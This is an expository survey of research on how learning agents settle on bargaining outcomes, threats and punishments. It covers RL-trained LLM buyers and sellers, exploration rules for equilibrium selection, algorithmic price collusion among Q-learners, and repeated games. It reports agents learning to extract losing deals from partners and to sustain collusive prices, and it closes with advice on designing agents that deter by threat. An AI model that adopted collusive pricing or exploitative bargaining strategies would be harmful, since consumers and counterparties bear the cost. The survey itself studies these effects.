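*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained both the buyer and the seller in a bargain. The two agents exchange messages and name prices simultaneously over several rounds. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, and both get nothing if they never trade. This resembles a Nash demand game with several attempts. Each agent has a limit beyond which a deal loses it money, and the distance between the two limits is the surplus. The agents keep no memory between bargains, so future rewards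 count only within a bargain.

Before any training, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reached a deal in at least 97.5% of bargains. When both sides knew each other's limits, the buyer got between 50% and 56% of the surplus.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its share of the surplus as the reward. When only the buyer learned, prices fell by about 45% of the surplus in the conditions it had trained on. When only the seller learned, they rose by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer was accepting deals at a loss when it could have refused and broken even. A seller that trains against such a buyer has little reason to restrain its demands.

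When one model learned both roles by playing itself, prices mostly shifted in the seller's favour. The agents also closed fewer deals, and their combined payoff fell by up to 14% of the surplus when only one side knew both sides' limits. The untrained agents were sampled at the same temperature, 0.7, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the losses. The agents therefore refused more often after training than before, and unlike threats that are never carried out, these refusals cost both sides money.

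Training of this kind often includes a penalty for departing from the original model, as it did here. The earlier calculation suggests how such a penalty would affect a threat copied from human text. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty applies only to replies the model makes, so the rarity of low offers again affects only how fast the model changes. The end point now also depends on the original model, because training multiplies that model's odds of accepting a low offer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model accepted 30% of low offers in the minigame before training, it would accept 54% afterwards with a β of 1, and the threat would survive. With a β of 0.1, it would accept almost all of them.

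None of these experiments tests that prediction, which would require a language-model responder that learns from its own rejections while the proposer learns too.

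## Can the choice of exploration rule decide which equilibrium agents reach?

In the experiments above, researchers fixed an exploration rule and then observed what the agents offered. A designer can instead choose the rule for the equilibrium it leads to. Even when exploration becomes vanishingly rare, two rules can lead the same pair of agents to opposite outcomes. In the ultimatum minigame, only one of those outcomes rests on a threat that is never carried out.

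### Exploring according to what each action pays

Log-linear learning applies the logit rule from the contract game to one agent at a time. In each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others repeat their last ones. The chosen agent picks each action with probability proportional to ε^(−payoff), where ε is the rate of mistakes. When ε is 0.01, an agent choosing between an action that would earn 3 and one that would earn 2 is 100 times as likely to pick the first.

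The long-run outcome is easy to find in potential games, where a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes action alone. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on equilibrium selection for multi-agent reinforcement learning, describe the classical result that as ε goes to zero, agents spend nearly all their time where the potential is highest.

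The equilibrium with the highest potential may not have the highest payoffs. In a two-player version of Bergin and Lipman's game, each player earns 8 if both choose strategy 1 and 6 if both choose strategy 2. If they start at strategy 1, the first player to switch loses 4 and the second gains 6 by following, so the potential is 2 higher when both choose strategy 2. With ε at 0.1, both players choose strategy 2 about 99% of the time, despite its lower payoffs.

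In the ultimatum minigame, log-linear learning removes the responder's threat to reject low offers. While the proposer offers high, the responder's plan for low offers drifts, and once the responder plans to accept them, the proposer gains by offering low. Returning to high offers requires a mistake that lowers one player's payoff by 1. With ε at 0.01, the players spend about 96% of the time with the proposer offering low and the responder willing to accept.

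Under another rule, published by Marden, Young and Pao in 2014, agents end up at the actions with the highest total payoff, even when these are not a Nash equilibrium, provided their payoffs are sufficiently interdependent. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, while a discontent one picks at random. After a change in play, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff), with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a higher payoff makes it more likely to become content. Selecting the highest total payoff favours strategy 1 in Bergin and Lipman's game, but it is little help in bargaining, because all divisions of a fixed pie have the same total.

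Zhang and colleagues extended such rules to stochastic games, where the agents' actions affect which situation, or state, they face next. In their method, a critic estimates what each action is worth in each state, including payoffs from later rounds. An actor then applies a rule such as log-linear learning in every state, treating these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game. For games with a fixed number of rounds, they proved that the long-run policies inherit the rule's selection property. A designer can therefore swap one rule for another and know which kind of equilibrium to expect.

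For the usual rules, those equilibria are Markov perfect, meaning that, as in subgame perfection, every agent's action is optimal even in states that play rarely reaches. If we model the minigame with the offer as a state, no Markov perfect equilibrium contains an empty threat, so changing the exploration rule will not reintroduce one.

### Exploring when the deal is poor

An agent can also explore more when it is doing badly overall, regardless of each action's payoff. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, worked out what outcomes this leads to in games that go on indefinitely. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, proved an earlier version of the result for one-shot games whose players see each other's actions.

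Learning takes place in epochs of many rounds. Each agent holds a belief about how the others behave in every state. It uses the logit rule to choose a smoothed best reply to this belief and plays it for the whole epoch. At the end, with some fixed probability, it tests the belief against what it has observed, which may be only a noisy signal of what the others did. If the data contradict the belief, the agent draws a new one at random.

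An agent whose belief passes the test may still draw a new one, and this is the exploration. It does so with probability

ξ^f(V)

Here *V* is the total discounted payoff that the agent expects under its belief, ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how rare exploration is, and *f* is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Wang and Wu call *f*(*V*) the transformed value. If ξ is 0.01 and *f*(*V*) = *V*, an agent that expects a payoff of 2 explores after one in every 10,000 passed tests, and an agent that expects 4 explores after one in every 100 million.

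Wang and Wu proved that, as ξ goes to zero, the stochastically stable states are the approximate equilibria that maximize the smallest transformed value.

Suppose a game has three equilibria, worth (6, 2), (4, 4) and (3, 5) to players 1 and 2. If both players use the rule *f*(*V*) = *V*, the smaller of the two players' transformed values is 2, 4 and 3 at the three equilibria, and the agents end up where it is largest, at (4, 4). If we halve player 2's transformed value and leave player 1's unchanged, the smaller values become 1, 2 and 2.5, so the agents end up at (3, 5) instead.

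| Equilibrium | Smallest value, common rule | Tree resistance | Smallest value, player 2 halved | Tree resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3, 5 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |

The selected equilibrium moves to (3, 5), which is the best of the three for player 2 and the worst for player 1.

The tree resistances show why the smallest transformed value at each equilibrium determines which one is selected. Agents leave an equilibrium only if one of them explores. The agent with the lowest transformed value is the most likely to explore, so its value is the resistance to leaving. Its new belief can change its behaviour so much that every agent's beliefs fail the next test. They all then draw new beliefs, which may take them to any other equilibrium without further exploration. The resistance therefore doesn't depend on the destination, unlike in Young's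 bargaining model, where conventions moved one unit at a time. A tree's total resistance is the sum of every equilibrium's smallest value except the root's, so the total is lowest when the root is the equilibrium with the largest smallest value.

The proof needs six assumptions:

- Payoffs and the movement between states change smoothly with the opponents' behaviour.
- Smoothing is slight, the test tolerates only small discrepancies, and the grid of possible beliefs is fine.
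- Play can reach every state from every other.
- Each agent has some action that would let it tell any two opposing policies apart.
- In any situation, each agent could adopt some belief that would upset everyone's current beliefs.
- Tests give wrong answers even more rarely than agents explore.

Wang and Wu construct a test that meets the last condition if epochs are long enough. The fifth condition, the least familiar, holds when the tolerance is small and each agent has more distinct smoothed replies than there are players.

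### Does it pay to be easily dissatisfied?

In the example, player 2 got a better deal because it was more willing to disrupt the equilibria it liked less. More generally, Wang and Wu state that if one player's transformed value is the lowest at every equilibrium, the process selects the equilibrium that is best for that player.

Three features of the rule limit what this means. First, if player 2 explored ten times as often at every value, nothing would change in the limit, just as a constant factor made no difference to Bergin and Lipman's result. Halving the transformed value has a much larger effect. At a value of 4, with ξ at 0.01, it raises the chance of exploring from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

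Player 2 must also explore less when its payoff is higher. If its transformed value were 1 at every equilibrium, all three equilibria would have a resistance of 1 and the process would favour none of them, so player 2 would gain nothing by disrupting good and bad deals equally.

Finally, the other side can halve player 1's transformed value too. The smallest values then become 1, 2 and 1.5, and (4, 4) is selected again. But at (4, 4) each agent now explores after one passed test in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. Two designers who compete this way may end up with the original division and a far less stable agreement.

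The theorem takes each agent's function *f* as given, so it doesn't predict which functions self-interested designers would choose. The only mechanism is that agreements that suit player 2 last longer. Player 2 doesn't intimidate player 1 into conceding, because player 1 never learns that player 2 is easily dissatisfied.

A designer who controls every agent's function can lead the agents to almost any efficient division. Suppose each agent explores very rarely when it earns at least what the designer's preferred equilibrium would give it, and much more often when it earns less. Then in every other equilibrium at least one agent explores often, unless that equilibrium gives everyone at least as much as the preferred one. This is close to Bergin and Lipman's finding that suitable mistake rates can select nearly any outcome. Here, however, if the function is strictly increasing, agents will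 not settle on an equilibrium when another one pays all of them more.

### The same threat under two rules

Wang and Wu's rule affects the threat in the minigame differently depending on how the responder decides. None of the papers includes the calculation for this case, but it is short.

Suppose the responder commits to a plan before it sees the offer, and the smoothing level is 0.05. When nearly all offers are high, the responder's two plans earn almost the same, so its smoothed best reply is to accept a low offer about half of the time. The proposer keeps offering high because low offers would earn it more only if the responder accepted them more than 2/3 of the time. This approximate equilibrium gives each side about 2, while the subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The smaller payoff is therefore about 2 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second,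 so under a common exploration rule the agents settle on high offers, and the responder keeps its threat to reject low ones.

| Game | Log-linear learning | Exploration that falls with value, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bergin and Lipman's game, two players | Both choose 2 and earn 6 | Both choose 1 and earn 8 |
| Minigame, responder commits to a plan | Low offers, accepted (3, 1) | High offers (2, 2) |

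The proposer's designer could reverse the second result by making the proposer's transformed value less than half of its actual value. The proposer would then be the more likely of the two agents to disrupt the high-offer equilibrium, and the agents would settle on low offers.

If the responder instead decides after seeing the offer, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds, the result no longer holds. The offer is now a state, and Wang and Wu require behaviour to be nearly optimal from every state. A responder that faces a low offer therefore almost always accepts, and no high-offer equilibrium remains for exploration to select. The two versions of QRE differed in the same way. Memory would change the result again, because a rejection could then affect later offers. Wang and Wu rely on such memory to show that their learners can sustain collusion.

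### What remains after exploration stops

Designers often start training with a lot of exploration and reduce it to zero. The agents' final behaviour is then an equilibrium of the original game, or close to one, but the earlier exploration may have determined which one.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) studied this question using a smooth form of Q-learning that combines the replicator dynamics with exploration, which pulls the probabilities of all actions closer together. For a fixed exploration rate, the resting points are quantal response equilibria. As the rate changes, some of these equilibria can merge and vanish, and agents that were at one of them must then move to one that remains.

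In Leonardos and Piliouras's Stag Hunt, a temporary rise in exploration can leave agents at the worse equilibrium for good. Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1.5 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual non-cooperation are both equilibria. Solving for the resting points shows that if the agents start at cooperation and their exploration rates rise together, cooperation falls gradually to about 82%. When the rate passes roughly 0.36, the cooperative resting point disappears, and the only one left is where the agents hardly ever cooperate. When exploration falls back to zero, they stay there and earn 1.5 each instead of 3. Leonardos and Piliouras found that enough exploration by a single agent has the same effect, whatever the other one does.

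In this class of games, where both agents prefer the same equilibrium, a large enough burst of exploration always leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. That can help if they began somewhere worse. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the payoffs.

Agents who prefer different equilibria are closer to bargainers. Leonardos and Piliouras used a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which agents 1 and 2 earn 1.5 and 1 if both choose the first action, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The outcome depended on when and how intensely the agents explored. With agent 1's exploration schedule held fixed, two different schedules for agent 2 led to different equilibria.

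The payoffs suggest that the agent that explores ends up with the worse deal. Suppose both agents are choosing the first action, which agent 1 prefers, and only agent 1 explores. When its exploration rate exceeds about 2.16, it chooses the first action less than two-thirds of the time, and agent 2 does better by switching to the second. If agent 1 then stops exploring, it has to switch too, and its payoff drops from 1.5 to 1. An agent that acts randomly is harder to coordinate with, so its opponent may as well choose the action it prefers. In Wang and Wu's model, by contrast, readiness to explore brought an agent a better deal. Exploration in that model breaks up the whole arrangement, and does so more often when the explorer is doing badly.

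Random behaviour helps the responder in the minigame because a random reply amounts to a punishment. Suppose all offers are low and the responder accepts them. If the responder's exploration rate rises above 1.44, the threshold from the earlier calculation, the proposer learns to offer high. Once low offers have stopped, the responder can stop exploring too. It then stays partly ready to reject low offers, because it no longer receives any that would teach it to accept them. A temporary burst of exploration can therefore leave behind a lasting threat that the responder doesn't have to carry out. The order matters, because if the proposer goes on exploring after the responder has stopped, low offers keep arriving and the responder learns to accept them.

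Learning is more predictable in competitive games with many agents. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) studied networks in which agents play their neighbours and all payoffs sum to zero. Such games can have infinitely many Nash equilibria, with different payoffs for the same agent. But if every agent explores at a positive rate, there is only one quantal response equilibrium, and learning approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action a positive probability. Slowly reducing exploration then selects a single approximate Nash equilibrium.

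All of the agents have to explore for the exploration rule to decide the equilibrium. In one test, seven agents in a row each tried to match the next agent's action and to differ from the previous one's. At the Nash equilibria, the even-numbered agents were indifferent between their two actions, much like a responder who never sees a low offer. Without exploration, these agents ended at a different mixture of the two actions in each of 100 runs. When only agents 1 to 3 explored, agents 4 and 6 still ended at different mixtures from run to run. When all seven explored, every run reached the same outcome.

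High exploration also leads to a single resting point in very large games, according to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024). Below a critical exploration rate, Q-learning's behaviour varied. A designer who lowers the rate therefore has most reason to watch the range where more than one outcome becomes possible.

Temporary influences other than exploration can also have a lasting effect. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tested a correction to the training update that accounts for the other agents' learning. A permanent correction can shift the point where learning stops away from a Nash equilibrium, so the intention was to use it only until the agents had entered the right basin of attraction. In 80 runs of a Stag Hunt, ordinary policy-gradient training reached cooperation in 25, training with a constant correction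 in 33, and training that later phased out the correction in 34. The gain therefore lasted after the correction was removed, but it was modest, and more than half of the runs still failed to reach cooperation.

### How far this is from large training runs

Wang and Wu's theorem describes the limit as exploration vanishes. Reducing exploration makes selection sharper, but it also makes agents take longer to leave an equilibrium, so a designer has to trade sharpness against speed. In the example with three equilibria, suppose that agents who leave one equilibrium are equally likely to arrive at either of the others. If ξ is 0.1, they spend about 82% of their time at (4, 4) and take around 1,000 tests to leave (3, 5). If ξ is 0.01, they spend about 98% of their time at (4, 4) but take around a million tests to leave (3, 5).

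Each test also comes at the end of a long epoch. In the minigame with a committed responder, the proposer makes only about one low offer in 22,000 rounds at the high-offer equilibrium, and it needs many low offers to check its belief about how the responder would reply.

The number of possible beliefs is a further obstacle. If an opponent has two actions and an agent describes its behaviour in steps of one-tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs for each state and about 26 billion for a game with ten states. After an upset, agents find their next equilibrium by drawing at random from this set. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method scales poorly, especially when agents remember more of the past. They also note that agents must know the rules of the game and start and end their epochs together, and that the version for repeated games needs coordinated restarts.

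The training of large neural networks meets few of these conditions. The networks don't choose from a finite list of beliefs, their exploration usually consists of random actions, and a run ends long before rare events could move the agents back and forth between equilibria. The results on temporary exploration are a better guide to such runs, because they describe how agents move from a particular starting point under a particular exploration schedule. But these results also come from small games with smooth, idealised learning, so they are more reliable for identifying how a training schedule could go wrong than for predicting where a given system will end up.

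## Do agents keep punishments they rarely use in repeated games?

When the same two agents play the ultimatum minigame repeatedly, a responder who rejects a low offer can make up the loss in later rounds, as the patient Q-learners could.

Suppose the proposer offers high and the responder threatens to reject any low offer. If she rejects one, the proposer goes back to offering high. If she accepts one, he makes low offers for the next two rounds, which she accepts, and then offers high again. With a discount factor of 0.9, rejecting a low offer means she gives up 1 now and gains 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 later, so she does better by carrying out the threat. The proposer gains nothing by making a low offer outside the two penalty rounds, and during those rounds he prefers to make low offers. The threat is therefore subgame perfect for any discount factor above about 0.62.

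In the repeated game, an accidental low offer gives the responder a reason to keep her threat, whereas in the one-shot game it gave her a reason to drop it. Mistakes still reduce earnings: if one offer in 100 is low by accident and she rejects it, both agents earn an average of 1.98 per round instead of 2. The loss is small because high offers resume at once. If a single low offer ended high offers for good, they would last only about 100 rounds on average.

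Drift can wear away even a credible threat, as in Nöldeke and Samuelson's example, and repetition doesn't stop this drift. Agents that learn by trial and error must first discover a punishment worth carrying out, then retain it while rarely using it.

### A price cut and its aftermath

The best-known evidence that they can do this comes from a pricing experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published in 2020. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated it on a large scale. Two firms with a cost of 1 per unit each choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 at the same time. Firm 1 then sells

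q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and firm 2's sales follow the same formula. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, which earns each firm 0.22. The price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93, which earns each of them 0.34.

Each firm is a Q-learning agent that remembers only the last pair of prices, so it distinguishes 225 situations. The discount factor is 0.95, and exploration falls to zero during training. In both studies, prices settled well above the Nash level.

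To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices returned to their earlier level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme, in which each firm keeps its price high to avoid retaliation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 1,024 pairs of agents. Before one firm cut its price, the average price was 1.775, about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price. After the cut, the rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, almost exactly to the Nash price. Both prices recovered in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The firm that cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut but lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

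### Does the retaliation deter anything?

Retaliation followed by a return to high prices resembles the responder's plan at the start of this section. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped the trained agents from learning further and tested whether the similarity extended beyond this pattern.

When they instead forced a firm to raise its price, its rival cut its own price, just as it had after a forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. In nine out of ten pairs, the firms also returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 situations. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore not evidence that the agents recognised the cut as cheating. Even untrained agents with random Q-values returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

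These two findings weaken the evidence for a punishment scheme but don't rule one out. A genuine scheme can respond to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, and can lead back to cooperation from any starting point, as the responder's plan does.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a more damaging test of whether cheating pays. They calculated each agent's best possible plan against its partner's frozen strategy, taking the partner's reactions into account. The plan would have raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The retaliation thus deters a single price cut followed by a return to normal, but not a better-planned series of prices.

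Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium along their usual price path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take that check to cover one price change at a time, which would make the two results compatible. They also trained five pairs until the pairs' behaviour met the original study's stricter test of stability. The average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Longer training may therefore strengthen deterrence, but five pairs are too few to show by how much.

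The agents also did badly with unfamiliar partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, prices ended only 13% of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price. This shows that the agents had not learned to deter partners in general. Their threats may still have been credible within the original pairs, because a punishment plan works only if the partner's plan fits it. In a similar test by Calvano and colleagues, agents that continued to learn partly restored high prices after tens of thousands of periods.

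Lopes de Moraes and De Losso blame declining exploration. As agents explore less, they visit fewer situations, and their estimates for the rest depend on a few early trials. Prices then stay high because neither agent tries the strategy that would profit from lowering them. They also review other experiments that produced high prices without threats. Hansen and colleagues found them with algorithms that cannot punish. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that high prices among short-sighted agents disappeared when the agents updated their estimates for every price after each round, including prices they had not charged.

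However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices from which neither agent would gain by deviating, and did so much faster than Q-learning did. It also notes that an agent cannot learn to collude while its rival chooses prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish cheating. Agents therefore need their rivals to be predictable enough for punishment to be noticeable, but they also need to explore enough to learn what happens when they cheat.

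### Forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma

Learning agents can find a credible punishment more easily in the prisoner's dilemma because it has far fewer situations to explore. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing. An agent that remembers the last round needs a plan for only four situations.

One such plan is called Pavlov, or win-stay lose-shift. The agent cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. If one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The player who defected gains 1 and loses 2 a round later, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff if the discount factor is above 1/2. Each player also does better by carrying out the punishment, because cooperating instead would give it 0 rather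 than 1 in that round and delay the return to cooperation.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to this plan, and observes similar behaviour in agents that use neural networks. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) finds that Pavlov is an equilibrium for learners that give enough weight to the future. Its simulations involved only four situations, but agents seldom tried cooperating right after their partner alone had defected, so their estimates of what cooperation would earn there improved very slowly.

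Agents may fail to find a credible punishment even when one exists. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports simulations in which Q-learners cooperate only under stricter conditions than stochastic stability implies. Calculating which outcome lasts longest can therefore predict cooperation that Q-learners don't achieve.

### Firms that test their beliefs

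The agents in Wang and Wu's model avoid the problem of untested situations because they regularly check their beliefs about each other. Wang and Wu applied the model to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They proved that, under certain conditions, the firms collude in every stochastically stable state of the learning process.

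Take two firms whose profit per unit is 12 minus their total output. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 4 and earn 16. If each produced only 3, both would earn 18, but either could raise its profit to 20 by producing 4 or 5.

In Wang and Wu's proof, both firms produce the smaller amount until the record shows that someone departed from it. As punishment, both then produce their Nash amount, 4, for a fixed number of rounds, and any departure during that time restarts the count. Neither firm has a reason to avoid carrying out the punishment, because producing 4 is the best reply to a rival that produces 4.

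The punishment must last long enough for the cheater's losses to outweigh the gain from cheating. In this example, the cheater gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every round of punishment. One round is too short, because a loss in the next round counts for slightly less than a gain now. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor is above 0.62.

Firms can punish an offence only while they remember it, so this plan needs a memory of at least two rounds. More generally, Wang and Wu proved that a longer memory never lowers the selected value, which is the lowest transformed value that any firm expects under its own beliefs. A firm with a longer memory can ignore the extra rounds and behave as before.

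Patience matters because the gain from cheating comes before the loss. Monitoring matters because errors in observing other firms' output can hide cheating or make an honest firm look like a cheat. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two-round punishment in the example still deters cheating if up to about 18% of observations are misleading, assuming false alarms and missed offences are equally common.

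False alarms also make long punishments expensive. The table shows the average profit per round in the example if one round in 100 produces a false alarm.

| Length of punishment | Average profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 17.96 |
| 20 rounds | 17.64 |
| Permanent | 16 from the first false alarm onwards |

Competing by producing 4 in every round remains an equilibrium, and many learning rules could settle on it. But under a common exploration rule, Wang and Wu's process favours the equilibrium in which the worst-off firm does best, so it cannot select competition if another equilibrium pays every firm more. The punishment plan shows that such an equilibrium exists when memory is long enough, firms are patient enough and observations are accurate enough. The firms needn't adopt that plan, and the theorem doesn't determine which punishments they will use.

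"Collusive" here means only that the lowest profit of any firm is higher than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. The result is stronger for identical firms, whose profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount.

The threats in the selected equilibria are also nearly credible in every situation that the firms can remember, unlike those of most Q-learning pairs. This takes a great deal of testing, because even a short memory distinguishes many situations. If each firm in the example can produce any whole number of units from 0 to 12, a two-round memory distinguishes at least 28,731, counting the opening rounds.

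### Which false beliefs survive testing?

Agents with limited time have to choose what to test. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which false beliefs would survive if people experimented only when the value of the information outweighed the loss from experimenting. Their main example is a law from the Code of Hammurabi that required an accused man to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death.

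The law makes sense if the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Suppose instead that it drowns half of the people who leap in, guilty or not, and that a crime is worth 2 to the criminal, a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser, and death is worth −10 to either. An accuser who tells the truth loses 5 on average, because the criminal survives half of the time. An accuser who lies faces the same risk and gains 2, so he loses only 3. But if he believes that the river always spares the innocent, he expects to lose 8 by lying, so he tells the truth. Crime then has an average payoff of 2 − 5 = −3 for the criminal, so few people commit crimes.

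If the law had relied on a belief that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people in Fudenberg and Levine's model would have committed a few crimes to see what happened and soon learned that lightning strikes regardless of guilt. The belief about the river is less likely to be disproved, because only accusers can test it, and they can do so only after someone has committed a crime.

A rough calculation shows how much an accuser's willingness to test the river depends on how often he testifies. Suppose his discount factor is 0.99 and he could learn from one false accusation whether the river punishes the guilty. If he testified in every round, he would try it as soon as he thought there was a 1.5% chance that the river ignores guilt. If he expected to testify in only one round out of 10,000, he would need to think the chance was about 60%, and at that point the false accusation would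 look worthwhile even without counting what he might learn from it.

Fudenberg and Levine proved a general version of this for games in which each player moves at most once in any play. As players live longer and become more patient, they lose false beliefs about what directly follows one departure from normal play, but can keep false beliefs about what would follow a second. In games with at most two moves in a row and no ties in a player's own payoffs, only subgame-perfect outcomes survive. The ultimatum minigame meets these conditions, so these learners end up with low offers.

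The theorem doesn't cover repeated games, but the same reasoning applies to the responder who rejects low offers to avoid two bad rounds. A proposer can test whether she would reject a low offer by making one. Her belief that accepting would bring more low offers matters only after he has made one, so she has little reason to test it. Suppose the proposer's plan drifted so that he would now return to high offers even if she accepted a low one. She could keep rejecting low offers for a long time, and he would keep making high ones, even though her original reason for rejecting no longer existed.

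Mistakes from other sources can show that such a belief is false. If crimes occur at a fixed rate, however low, accusers who are patient enough will find it worthwhile to test the river, and the superstition will not last. But for any given level of patience, the superstition survives if crimes are rare enough.

### Practice on a pointless rule

Punishing can also take skill, which agents may not learn if they rarely practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that enforcing a pointless rule can provide that practice.

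An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes the experiment in detail. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a grid and collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the poison reduces the value of every later berry to 1 point. The delay makes it very hard for agents to work out which kind is poisonous.

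Agents can fire a beam at one another. The user loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry breaks a taboo, and the other agents see the offender change colour. An agent that hits a marked offender receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In other groups, a second, harmless berry is also taboo.

Agents without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo first learned to stop hitting innocent agents, then to hit offenders, and only after that to avoid the forbidden berries. Punishments became rarer as compliance improved. Groups with an additional, pointless taboo broke the rules more often at first, because there were two rules to break, but later ate fewer forbidden berries and avoided the poison better than groups with one taboo.

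Practice lowered reward, since every correct punishment took 20 points off the group's total. The pointless taboo raised total reward only in the middle of training, but its effect on accuracy lasted longer. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents after they had apparently learned not to, while none of the groups with both taboos did.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would keep a punishment that reduces their own reward. Köster and colleagues gave the agents the rules and rewarded them for enforcement, so every successful punishment directly increased the punisher's reward. The agents still had to learn to recognise and catch offenders. More offences gave them more practice, and the same movements worked for both taboos.

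### Building agents that deter by threat

To find out whether an agent's threat would hold, a designer needs to search for the best way to exploit the agent. Forcing one deviation and watching the response is not enough, since most of the pricing agents would have passed that test. The designer should also test the agent with partners it did not train with, because a threat that depends on one partner's habits may fail when that partner is replaced or retrained.

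If false alarms are possible, the agent should use the shortest punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating, with some margin for undetected cheating. Wang and Wu's firms can work out this length because they know the payoffs and test their beliefs in every situation. An agent without that knowledge has to get it from exploration. Reducing exploration to zero too early can therefore leave the agent with a response that looks like a threat but fails against a clever opponent.

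It also matters who would discover that a threat was empty. Opponents who can profit by testing it will probably do so. But if the threat depends on the punisher's belief about what would happen if it didn't punish, that belief may go untested for much longer. The threat will then seem reliable, but it can collapse if a run of accidents gives the punisher a reason to experiment.

Designers can preserve a rarely used punishment by staging offences during training. In the repeated minigame, staged low offers could teach the responder to reject, but only if the exercise includes the rounds that follow, because the better offers in those rounds make rejection worthwhile. In the one-shot version, staged low offers would teach the responder to accept.
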